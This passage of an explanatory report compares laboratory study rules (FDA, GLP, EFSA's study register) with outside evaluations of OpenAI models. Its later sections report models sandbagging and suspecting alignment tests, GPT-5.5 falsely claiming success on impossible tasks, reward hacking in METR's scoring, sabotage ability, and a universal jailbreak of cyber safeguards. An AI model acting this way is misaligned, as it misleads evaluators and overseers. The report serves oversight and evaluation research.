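But the FDA still expects sponsors to "independently verify all testing results", which is difficult to do from a report. Taken literally, this could mean repeating every test. A more practical sponsor would ask for the raw data, compare them with the report and visit while the animals were still in the laboratory. An unannounced visit might reveal that the laboratory had no guinea pigs to test. It would not help much if the laboratory ran the test but replaced an awkward result with a plausible one from another customer's study, because the sponsor would not have seen that study's report. The FDA may have both reports in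 its files.

The proposed duty to document contractors' qualifications would have given inspectors records to request from a device company. It probably would not have exposed the copying, because training records and certificates can be complete even when the results are invented. BIO's version would also have left the laboratory to keep those records itself.

The device cases weaken BIO's claim that the study director's control and the laboratory's management are enough. Both the study director and the managers work for the laboratory. If the laboratory is fabricating results, a clear line of responsibility inside it lets the FDA identify who is to blame, but only after someone outside has discovered the fabrication.

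## The European register of commissioned studies

The laboratories in the FDA's device cases produced false results. Genuine results can also mislead a regulator if some are missing, and under GLP the sponsor decides what to submit. Since March 2021, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has therefore kept a register of the studies that companies order for the products it assesses. Those products include pesticides, food and feed additives, enzymes, genetically modified crops and novel foods (foods not regularly eaten in Europe before May 1997).

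### Studies that Europe did not receive

Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, measured how often companies left developmental neurotoxicity studies out of their European applications. In these studies, female rats receive a pesticide while pregnant and nursing, and scientists examine the brains and behavior of their young. Mie and Rudén found 35 such studies that companies had sent to the EPA in the United States and should also have sent to European regulators. Nine were missing from the most recent European applications, and the researchers could not find a justification for any of the omissions.

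One of the nine concerned the insecticide abamectin. Syngenta sponsored the study in 2005 and had it repeated in 2007, but European regulators did not have it until about ten years later, when Austria, which was reviewing abamectin for the EU, asked for it. They then lowered the safe intake because young rats in the study had matured late. Intake from some earlier uses, such as on apples, may exceed the new limit. Two more of the missing studies affected regulators' decisions once they had them.

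The count does not show that anyone hid a study on purpose. Syngenta was not among the five companies that applied to renew abamectin's approval in 2016, and those five may not have known about its study. The method also cannot detect a study that a company kept from both American and European regulators.

European law already required a pesticide application to include a full report of the studies conducted, or a justification for leaving something out. But regulators had no list of studies to compare with the application, and Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which a company had faced a penalty.

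### The glyphosate dispute

Political pressure for new rules came from a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. *The EU endocrine disruptors' regulation and the glyphosate controversy* reports that companies could treat their full reports of animal studies as commercial secrets, so outside scientists could not check them. A European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer, called for a ban on glyphosate. The Commission's *Reinforcing trust in scientific studies on food products* (2021) explains that the Commission proposed the new law in April 2018, after replying to the petition. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2019.

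The law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019). Its preamble mentions public concern that EFSA relies mainly on industry studies, but the law leaves companies to commission and pay for most studies. The reasoning is that a company should have to prove its product safe, because otherwise public authorities would have to prove it unsafe before they could ban it. In serious controversies, the Commission can have EFSA order extra studies at public expense.

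The law requires EFSA to publish the studies supporting an application, except for confidential details. Publication answers the complaint about secrecy, but if the company left a study out of its application, publication does not reveal it.

Mie and Rudén (2022), in *What you don't know can still hurt you*, found such a study on a form of glyphosate itself. Syngenta had sponsored it in 2001, and it showed an effect on the activity of young rats. Syngenta was one of the companies that applied to renew glyphosate's approval, but the companies' application did not include the study.

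This omission is less serious than it sounds, because the study tested a glyphosate salt that is no longer sold and that the application did not cover. The European Chemicals Agency said it could not tell whether the salt or an impurity had caused the effect. Mie and Rudén think the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity.

### Two notifications for one study

Article 32b, which the 2019 law added to the EU's general food law (Regulation 178/2002), sets the rules for the register. A company that commissions or carries out a study to support an application must notify EFSA "without delay" of the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the starting and planned completion dates. In practice, the company must do this before the study starts. Liu and Livaniou's EFSA slides, *New Food Enzyme Guidance* (2021), list late notification among the things a company must justify.

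EFSA's form also asks for the type of study, its objective, the test item and the quality standard, such as GLP. The duty covers any study meant to support an application, so a sponsor cannot avoid it by running a study outside GLP. The sponsor might avoid it by calling the study exploratory research, since the duty depends on the study's purpose.

The laboratory must separately notify EFSA of the same study and name the company that ordered it. EFSA's *Notification of studies and pre-submission advice* (2021) shows how the system links the two notifications. Either party can notify first. The other then gets an e-mail, checks the entry and confirms it, adding remarks if necessary. The document's diagram allows 30 days for this step. Either party can later change or withdraw the notification, but the system alerts the other and keeps the history.

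Suppose a rat study has an even chance of detecting a weak harmful effect. A company that ran three of them would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one that found nothing. If only companies had to notify, the company could wait for the results, register a clean study late and omit any that found the effect. Because laboratories must notify as well, the company would also need every laboratory that found the effect to keep quiet.

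A laboratory has less reason than its customer to break the law over one product. But the sanctions in Article 32b all apply to the application, so the article sets no penalty for a laboratory that fails to notify a study. A laboratory that depends on one large customer might risk not notifying.

The laboratory's duty to tell EFSA about a study also applies only inside the EU, unless an agreement with another country extends it there. If a company orders its study from a laboratory in a country without such an agreement, only the company has to tell EFSA.

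The law also covers the design of studies for products already on the market. A company that wants to renew an approval must first tell EFSA which studies it plans and how it will do them. EFSA invites public comments for three weeks and then gives advice. A scientist who thinks the company has chosen an insensitive strain of rat, as critics said of some BPA studies, can object before the study begins.

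### What a missing study costs

The penalty for breaking these rules is delay. It applies unless the company has a valid justification, which Article 32b does not define.

| Problem | Consequence | When the process resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The application contains a study that nobody notified in advance | The application is not valid | Six months after the company notifies the study and reapplies |
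| The application leaves out a notified study | The application is not valid | Six months after the company reapplies with the study |
| EFSA discovers during its assessment that a notified study is missing or incomplete | EFSA's deadline is suspended | Six months after the company submits all the data |

The rules penalise late notification even when a company has openly submitted the study, because without a penalty companies could wait to see the results before deciding which studies to register. The six-month delay discourages this but doesn't prevent it. A company with two bad studies and one good one, none of them registered, could notify only the good one late, wait six months and apply again.

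### An enzyme study stopped in week nine

In this invented example, a company wants to sell a new enzyme for baking bread. In January it notifies EFSA of a 90-day rat study that will start in February at a German laboratory. The laboratory receives an e-mail and confirms the entry.

In week nine, blood tests suggest liver damage. The company stops the study, as GLP allows, and withdraws its notification. It then orders a second study with a lower top dose from another laboratory, and notifies EFSA of that one too. The second study finds no harm. The following March, the company applies for approval and includes only the second study.

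EFSA's staff use the application's identification number to look up its study notifications. The company had to obtain this number before notifying any studies and must report it when it applies. The record of the withdrawn study is still in the system, so the staff check whether the company has justified the withdrawal.

The company might reply that the rats' feed was contaminated. EFSA would probably accept this if the laboratory's records supported it. But if the company wrote only that it no longer needed the study, EFSA would have good reason to reject the explanation, and the European Commission, which decides whether an enzyme application is valid, could turn the application down.

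Suppose the company reapplies on May 1 and includes everything the first laboratory recorded before the study stopped. The validity check could not begin until November 1, and EFSA's scientists would start their assessment only after that check. They would then see the blood results from week nine as well as the clean study. They might still find the enzyme safe, for example if only the highest dose had caused damage and nobody could eat that much of it in bread.

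The company could also give up on the enzyme and never apply. EFSA would then know that the study existed but would not have its results.

### Rejected applications and complaints

By mid-October 2021, after less than seven months, the register contained 1,699 notifications for new applications (EFSA, 2021). The total had reached 26,473 by November 2024 (EFSA, 2024).

EFSA had terminated more than half of the novel food applications submitted since 2021 for not complying with the new rules, and then terminated four more within three months, according to NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023). The main cause was confusion about which studies companies had to notify, and EFSA revised its guidance to explain this. The consultancy FoodChain ID reported that EFSA had also rejected applications for additives, enzymes, plastics and recycling processes because of missing or late notifications.

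Companies seem to have learned the rules since then. For products other than pesticides, the number of applications found valid was just under half the number received in 2021 and 2022, and about 94 percent of the number received in the next two years. Some of the later applications may have been corrected versions of ones that had failed earlier. Of the 286 pesticide applications received by November 2024, 182 had been found admissible. The figures do not show how many of the others had problems with notifications and how many had other faults or were still waiting for a decision.

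None of this shows how many companies tried to hide a study. An application that fails because somebody did not know that a routine test had to be notified counts the same as one that fails because somebody hid a result. The cases NutraIngredients described look like confusion.

Companies still complain about the cost and paperwork. In NutraIngredients' *EFSA puts F&B at 'competitive disadvantage'* (2025), a trade association for food ingredients said the first review of a novel food application took about seven months instead of 30 days. EFSA (2026) said in its annual report for 2025 that it had told about 98 percent of applicants outside pesticides on time whether their applications were complete. Both statements could be true if the official time limit excludes the time EFSA spends waiting for companies to supply missing information. Companies find other parts of the process slow besides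 the register, and they also object to repeated requests for more data.

The trade groups made these complaints while the Commission was evaluating EFSA's work from 2017 to 2024. Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025) reports that 59 of the 188 respondents to the public consultation were from industry, and gives March 28, 2026 as the deadline for the evaluation. In November 2025, Euroseeds (2025), the seed industry's association, published an industry letter asking the Commission to act urgently to make risk assessment more efficient.

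The EU is now negotiating a package of changes to its food and feed safety laws, known as the omnibus. The draft from the Council of the EU (2026) lists ten regulations to amend, but not Regulation 178/2002, which contains Article 32b. A Council document from June shows that negotiations with the Parliament were still to come, so the list could change. The consumer group foodwatch has complained to the European Ombudswoman about how the Commission prepared the omnibus, but not about the register.

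### The register and the master schedule

Master schedules also include studies that a sponsor never submits, but each laboratory keeps its own schedule. To find every study of the baking enzyme, an inspector would have to know which laboratories the company had used and ask each of them, perhaps in several countries. EFSA can look up the product in one database. It can also hold up the application if a study is missing. GLP gives no such power to an inspector who notices an unsubmitted study.

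The laboratory's master schedule covers more kinds of product than EFSA's register. The 90-day study of the industrial solvent would be on the schedule but not in the register, because EFSA does not assess industrial solvents.

The public cannot see the master schedule and can see only part of the register. EFSA publishes a notification only after it has received the matching application and decided which parts of the studies to disclose. If the company abandoned its enzyme after the poor blood results, the notification would stay confidential. A competitor developing a similar enzyme might then repeat the experiment on another group of rats.

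The register also does not show whether a laboratory did the work properly. EFSA still relies on the national monitoring authorities to check that. In 2025 EFSA selected 18 studies for its annual program of GLP audits and requested three more audits for particular reasons. In one of the 17 audits finished by the end of that year, which included some from earlier programs, the auditors could not confirm that the study had followed GLP.

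The register's largest gap is older studies, because it covers only those commissioned or started since March 27, 2021. Mie and Rudén counted 318 pesticide substances approved in the EU, leaving out microorganisms and some low-risk substances, and only four had received their first approval in the previous five years. Companies do not normally repeat old studies when they renew an approval, so for many years EFSA will rely mostly on studies that predate the register.

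Mie and Rudén suggest using the master schedules to find the missing studies. Inspectors may already hold copies going back many years, and could compare them with the studies in pesticide applications. They could start with a few laboratories or countries to find out how common the problem is. A complete search for even one pesticide would need help from inspectors around the world, because its manufacturer could have ordered studies in any country.

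## OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

GLP determines who directs a study, who signs the report and who may inspect the records, whatever the sponsor and the laboratory write in their contract. An AI developer and an outside evaluator decide most of these matters between themselves. OpenAI keeps the terms of such contracts confidential, but its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes several passages from them and describes the work it commissions.

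### Three kinds of work

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams examine how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory experiments, and whether it could attack computer systems.

This work is closest to the solvent study, but the solvent company ordered a test whose design the OECD had already published. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, evaluations of the most capable models lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. An evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, therefore both designs and runs the test.

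OpenAI uses methodology reviews when outsiders could not practically do the work themselves. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the company trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organizations have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers its results and the details of its training method. Over several weeks the reviewers made recommendations, some of which changed the final experiments. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

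The reviewers did much the same job as the second pathologist in a rat study, who checks slides that a colleague has already read. OpenAI disclosed more than the OECD asks for in pathology, where two pathologists who work in parallel and settle a disagreement may record it only in the study file. But OpenAI ran the experiments and drew the conclusions, so nobody outside the company had a study director's responsibility for them.

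Outsiders play a smaller part in expert probing. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that answers even harmful requests. The specialists then filled in surveys on how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used the answers in its own assessment and described the exercise in the system cards. Completing a survey does not mean vouching for OpenAI's conclusions, so readers need to know which kind of external testing a system card refers to.

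### Access and payment

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators the model it plans to release. If the work requires it, OpenAI can also provide early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, some of its own test results, and the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Evaluators can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if its safeguards make it refuse to discuss them, and the chain of thought may be the only evidence that a model failed a test on purpose.

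Some evaluators also get "zero-data retention", which means OpenAI does not store their prompts or the model's answers. This helps keep their test questions secret. It may also leave the evaluator with the only copy of the raw data, and the published excerpts do not require anyone to archive that data.

Under GLP, the sponsor and the laboratory must also agree on a way to verify the identity of the test item. The excerpts from OpenAI's agreements include no equivalent. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which sends requests to OpenAI's computers and returns the answers, so METR relied on OpenAI to connect it to the right model. An evaluator could repeat some tests after the release and see whether the results match, but this is less direct than measuring a chemical's spectrum.

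OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that "no payment is ever contingent on the results". That rules out a bonus for a reassuring report, but an evaluator that wants OpenAI to hire it again still has a reason to please the company.

Some evaluators, including METR, accept no compensation for their evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Donations fund most of METR's work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR discloses that it uses large amounts of free access to developers' models, which OpenAI would count as a form of compensation but METR does not count as funding. Donors could presumably cover some of the cost of this access, but they could not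 buy METR access to a model before its release.

### What the contract excerpts allow

An evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but it may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. OpenAI must also review the text and approve it in writing before the evaluator publishes it or discloses it to anyone, even if it contains nothing confidential.

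OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include its unreleased models, everything they produce and any work the evaluator creates by using them. A separate excerpt adds the evaluator's work product in general, with no mention of whether the model is public. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 programming tasks, runs an unreleased model on them and finds that it solves 130. The evaluator could probably keep control of the tasks if it could show that it had them before the contract began. The score of 130 would be OpenAI's confidential information, even though the evaluator designed and ran the test.

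OpenAI may also own the work. Depending on the contract, either the evaluator "retains" the right to use what it has produced, or OpenAI "licenses back" the work, which it can do only if it owns the work.

A model counts as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so results from an early version, or from one without safeguards, could remain confidential after OpenAI releases the finished model. Those results may be the most informative about what the model can do. The evaluator could rerun the test on the public version, but that version might refuse the tasks.

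Another excerpt, apparently from a different form of contract, is less restrictive. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and a researcher may publish non-commercial results from the version OpenAI has released to the public. METR lists evaluations of nine OpenAI models between August 2024 and June 2026, so a result kept confidential for two years might describe a model that few people still use.

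OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and the full contracts may settle questions that the excerpts leave open. The table compares them with GLP.

| Question | GLP study | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan? | The study director, and the sponsor where national law requires it | No counterpart; in independent evaluations, the evaluator chooses its methods |
| Who signs the report? | The study director, who accepts responsibility for the data | No counterpart; the evaluator writes its report and OpenAI approves publication |
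| Who may delay it? | The sponsor, by not answering, unless the plan or contract sets a deadline | OpenAI, by not approving it; the excerpts set no deadline |
| Who keeps the records? | The laboratory, in its archive | The excerpts do not specify |
| Who may inspect them? | The monitoring authority, regardless of the contract | No counterpart; the evaluator may disclose them if a law or court order requires it |

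A contract laboratory usually cannot publish its sponsor's study either. But if the sponsor submits the study, a regulator gets the whole report, including conclusions the sponsor dislikes. An AI evaluation is written largely for the public, so whoever controls publication decides whether most of its readers ever see it. A chemical company has a similar power when it decides whether to submit a study. OpenAI can also make its approval depend on changes to the text. A study director who rejects a sponsor's comments can still sign and archive the report, but an evaluator who rejects OpenAI's comments may be unable to show its report to anyone.

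An inspector can also find an unsubmitted GLP study on the laboratory's master schedule. OpenAI's excerpts do not provide for such a list, and an evaluator's own security rules may hide that an evaluation took place. METR (2026), for example, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working directly on the model are allowed to know which developer it came from, and the policy warns staff that even denying access to a model can reveal information.

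There are good reasons for the secrecy, but it makes internal checking harder. Only the people at METR who work on an evaluation can see the model's answers, so an independent checker like GLP's quality assurance staff would need special permission to read the transcripts.

Auditors already have names for some of these roles. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, applies the roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors who check things other than financial accounts. The standard separates the party responsible for what is being examined from the party that commissions the examination, which may be a regulator. A GLP sponsor is usually both, and so is OpenAI. When OpenAI asks for a review of its own experiments, it has also done the measuring. Neither the standard's "practitioner" nor an AI evaluator exactly matches a study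 director, because GLP gives that job to a named individual.

### How OpenAI has used its approval

OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5 and a report by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, among the work that outside evaluators published after OpenAI reviewed it. METR's November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR says this was because it had received sensitive information.

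The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has the same note and explains it. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change it considered a problem. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on.

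This is good evidence that OpenAI did not distort that report, because METR volunteered the weakness in its own position and had little to gain from doing so. It is much weaker evidence about evaluations in general, because an evaluator whose report OpenAI had blocked might not be free to mention it. An informal understanding also depends on the people who reached it, and a new legal team could rely on the contract instead.

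OpenAI's description of the review is a little broader than METR's because it includes factual accuracy. Most corrections of fact are harmless, but some judgments can look like facts. For instance, METR had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a task when it exploited a bug in the test, and METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on that decision. A company that disagreed could call the decision inaccurate. A GLP sponsor could make the same argument in its comments on a draft report, but QA should audit the report after that.

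### Why developers want to review reports

To test a model properly, an evaluator may need information that would be valuable to a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers should provide only the information necessary and protect their training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also says that a detailed description of a model's safeguards could help somebody get around them. An evaluator might accidentally include such details in a report, and nobody can withdraw them once the report is public.

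METR agrees with much of this. It thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence. Without a review, a developer might tell its evaluators less.

These reasons support a right to remove particular facts, but they are a weaker case for a veto over the whole report. A few months before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had worked under terms that separated the two. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public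 facts METR could disclose, but it had no right to approve the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent all four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

A week's notice with no veto is close to the OECD's advice that laboratories set a deadline for the sponsor's comments. Other terms of the pilot were weaker than GLP's. Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information, so a reader would never have known it had taken part. A sponsor can stop a GLP study too, but the study director has to explain why, and the study stays on the master schedule.

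METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Outsiders cannot check whether these omissions were good editing. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A second exercise ran from August to October 2026.

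METR published a critical review of one of the four companies despite their good relations. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that a catastrophe was very unlikely to result from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument. This is a criticism of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is high. Anthropic had given METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR later updated its review, published both versions and explained the differences. Under GLP, a study director who corrects a final report must do something similar.

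The pilot and the review suggest that Anthropic and Google have accepted more editorial independence than OpenAI's 2025 excerpts allow. OpenAI also accepted it in the pilot, but three months later METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms therefore seem to depend on the project at least as much as on the company. The Frontier Model Forum says only that its members often differ in how they approach outside assessment.

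### The request to use Codex

OpenAI has also tried to shape the tests themselves. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which asks outside teams that measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI calls this a "common floor" and says evaluators should test a model in the kind of setup its users are likely to have, not only through a stripped-down interface.

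The technical argument is sound. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the earlier steps and kept the relevant details available. The amount of computing also matters. In a British government test that OpenAI cites, performance improved by up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and it was still rising at the higher budget. A small budget, like a poor harness, can therefore lead an evaluator to judge a dangerous model harmless.

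A developer that wanted reassuring results would have no reason to correct that error. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety frameworks in which a model that crosses a capability threshold needs further safeguards, so a low score can spare the developer from adding them. OpenAI's request tends to raise scores, which is the opposite of choosing a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen.

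But high scores also help to sell models. OpenAI suggests that evaluators could compare coding agents by running every developer's model in the same open-source harness, and gives Codex as its example. OpenAI has presumably built Codex to suit its own models, so a rival's model might do worse in it for reasons largely unrelated to ability. The playbook also accepts using several standard harnesses, which would be fairer.

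Codex is a less obvious choice for testing how a model behaves than for testing what it can do. METR believes the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. A developer that writes those prompts could reduce the cheating evaluators see without making the model more honest elsewhere. OpenAI says its playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behavior.

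GLP has no rule about harnesses, but it lets a sponsor discuss the method before the study starts and lend the laboratory an instrument, which the laboratory must then check. OpenAI's request is mostly help by that standard, because OpenAI made it publicly and in general terms, before anyone had the results of a particular test, and an evaluator can read the code of the open-source version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up Codex, and its report still compared the model's rate of cheating with that of other models in METR's own harness.

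The help would become influence if an evaluator could use only Codex, or had too little time to go beyond the baseline. An evaluator can guard against both by also running its own harness and reporting the two results side by side. But if the results differed on an unreleased model, the evaluator would need OpenAI's approval to publish the difference.

### A shared fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), who both work on AI risk at nonprofits, propose that developers should not control payments to assessors. They worry that small evaluators will come to depend on the companies they assess. They cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

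Under their plan, the leading AI companies would each pay a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At their suggested rate of 0.05 percent, a company that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate off a company after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

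The plan resembles the proposal that regulators should hire independent researchers to test chemicals and bill the industry, but a regulator can compel payment. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and recruit its founding members, so at first a company that disliked the evaluators could presumably stop contributing. They acknowledge that evaluators need standards and sufficient access as well as funding.

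The fund would not make METR more financially independent of developers, because METR already takes no fees from them. METR would still depend on OpenAI for access to unreleased models, and OpenAI could still ask it to sign the same confidentiality agreement before granting that access.

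## One AI model tested by several evaluators

When several outside evaluators test the same AI model, someone has to put their findings together. OpenAI did this itself for GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, dated April 23, 2026, includes short accounts of work by five named organizations among many pages on OpenAI's own tests.

Two of the five are government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, Irregular is a security company that tests how well models can hack, and Apollo Research tests for scheming. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about each evaluation. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

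| Evaluator | Risk | Version and safeguards | Time | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological misuse | Two pre-release checkpoints, with content filters off | April 2 to 9 | Its own report |
| CAISI | Biological misuse and hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one that refused less | Not given | None cited in the card |
| Irregular | Hacking | Not given | Not given | The card links to a description of one test suite |
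| AISI | Hacking, and the safeguards against it | The same description as for CAISI, plus versions with safeguards | Six hours to find a jailbreak; otherwise not given | Its own published evaluation |
| Apollo Research | Sandbagging, deception and sabotage | A "representative checkpoint" of the final model and an earlier one | Not given | None cited in the card |

OpenAI also had outside specialists attack its cyber safeguards, but did not name them.

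### Apollo Research's sandbagging test

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes it as one way a model may respond when it detects a test. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a rat can't deliberately change the state of its liver.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, by giving it questions with and without an incentive to score below 50 percent. With the incentive, the model answered 99.6 percent correctly. On another sandbagging test, it scored 100 percent both with and without a reason to do badly. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. GPT-5 had sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, according to Apollo's earlier report, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*.

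But in 52 percent of the samples with the incentive, GPT-5.5 wrote something that Apollo rated as a moderate or strong sign that it suspected an alignment test. In some, it named a "sandbagging/deception eval". Without the incentive the figure was zero, so the incentive seems to have prompted the suspicion. GPT-5.5 may not tend to sandbag, or it may avoid sandbagging when it suspects a test.

The numbers somewhat support the more reassuring explanation. Only 0.4 percent of the answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48 percent of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model's accuracy on those samples would still be about 99 percent. This argument fails if the model suspected a test without saying so in writing, which Apollo could not measure this way.

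When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 was also better at sabotage than the earlier models. But Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than they did.

METR warned in its report on the later GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

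### AISI's cyber evaluation

AISI tested the model's hacking ability with short tasks that each require a particular skill, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an attacker must work through step by step.

GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five attempts on 90.5 percent of the expert-level short tasks, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, respectively. These figures fit a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19, four more than GPT-5.4. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on short tasks overall, but noted that the lead was within the margin of error.

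One range simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. The best model had completed it in three of ten, and GPT-5.4 had never finished. AISI said this might mean GPT-5.5 could attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself once inside. The range had no defensive tools, so the result does not extend to well-protected companies.

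GPT-5.5 failed on another range, which simulated an industrial control system. The Decoder, citing AISI's account, reported that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT steps before the control system. The failure is therefore poor evidence about whether it could attack the control system itself. Performance was still improving at AISI's limits of 50 million tokens for a short task and 100 million for a range.

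These results are already old. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved a harder range in which AISI had not deliberately planted any way to break in.

AISI's experts also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted over several steps.

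OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. It gave AISI a version to test, but a configuration problem in that version prevented AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that confirmation.

OpenAI reported that its final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from the unnamed specialists' campaigns. AISI's jailbreak came from a separate exercise, so this result does not show whether the final configuration blocked it too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that AISI had not been able to test this, though it had the expertise and public trust to settle the question.

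### How METR's scoring changed a headline figure

METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 by May 2026, but its estimate for GPT-5.4 shows how much depends on one evaluator's judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks at which a model should succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results.

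Some successes are reward hacks, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for these. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Smith, in an article for gentic.news, put GPT-5.4's horizon at about 5.7 hours if reward hacks count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. The site labels the article AI-generated, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The difference was larger for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR estimated at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

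Both scoring rules are applied to the same runs, just as the pathologists in the dispute read the same slides. Counting hacks as failures makes sense for measuring how much work a model can do without hacking. But the hacks are also important evidence for anyone worried about a model getting around restrictions, and a single number would hide them.

OpenAI's summaries of the three cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5 do not mention how Irregular, CAISI or AISI treated such attempts, so a reader cannot tell whether all three defined a solved task the same way.

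### Summaries instead of reports

Each evaluator of GPT-5.5 worked to its own plan, and no outside scientist directed the evaluations as a whole. The evaluations therefore resemble a package of separate GLP studies much more than a multi-site study.

But a GLP sponsor has to submit the full, unaltered report of each study. The card contains summaries, some very short. CAISI's entire cyber assessment takes up two paragraphs. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reviewed the card in *GPT 5.5* and called it "stingy" next to the much longer ones Anthropic publishes.

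Readers can check OpenAI's summary where the evaluators published more themselves. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak matches reports of what AISI published. OpenAI also included SecureBio's unwelcome conclusion that the model's potential to help experts plan an attack was still "a critical biosecurity consideration".

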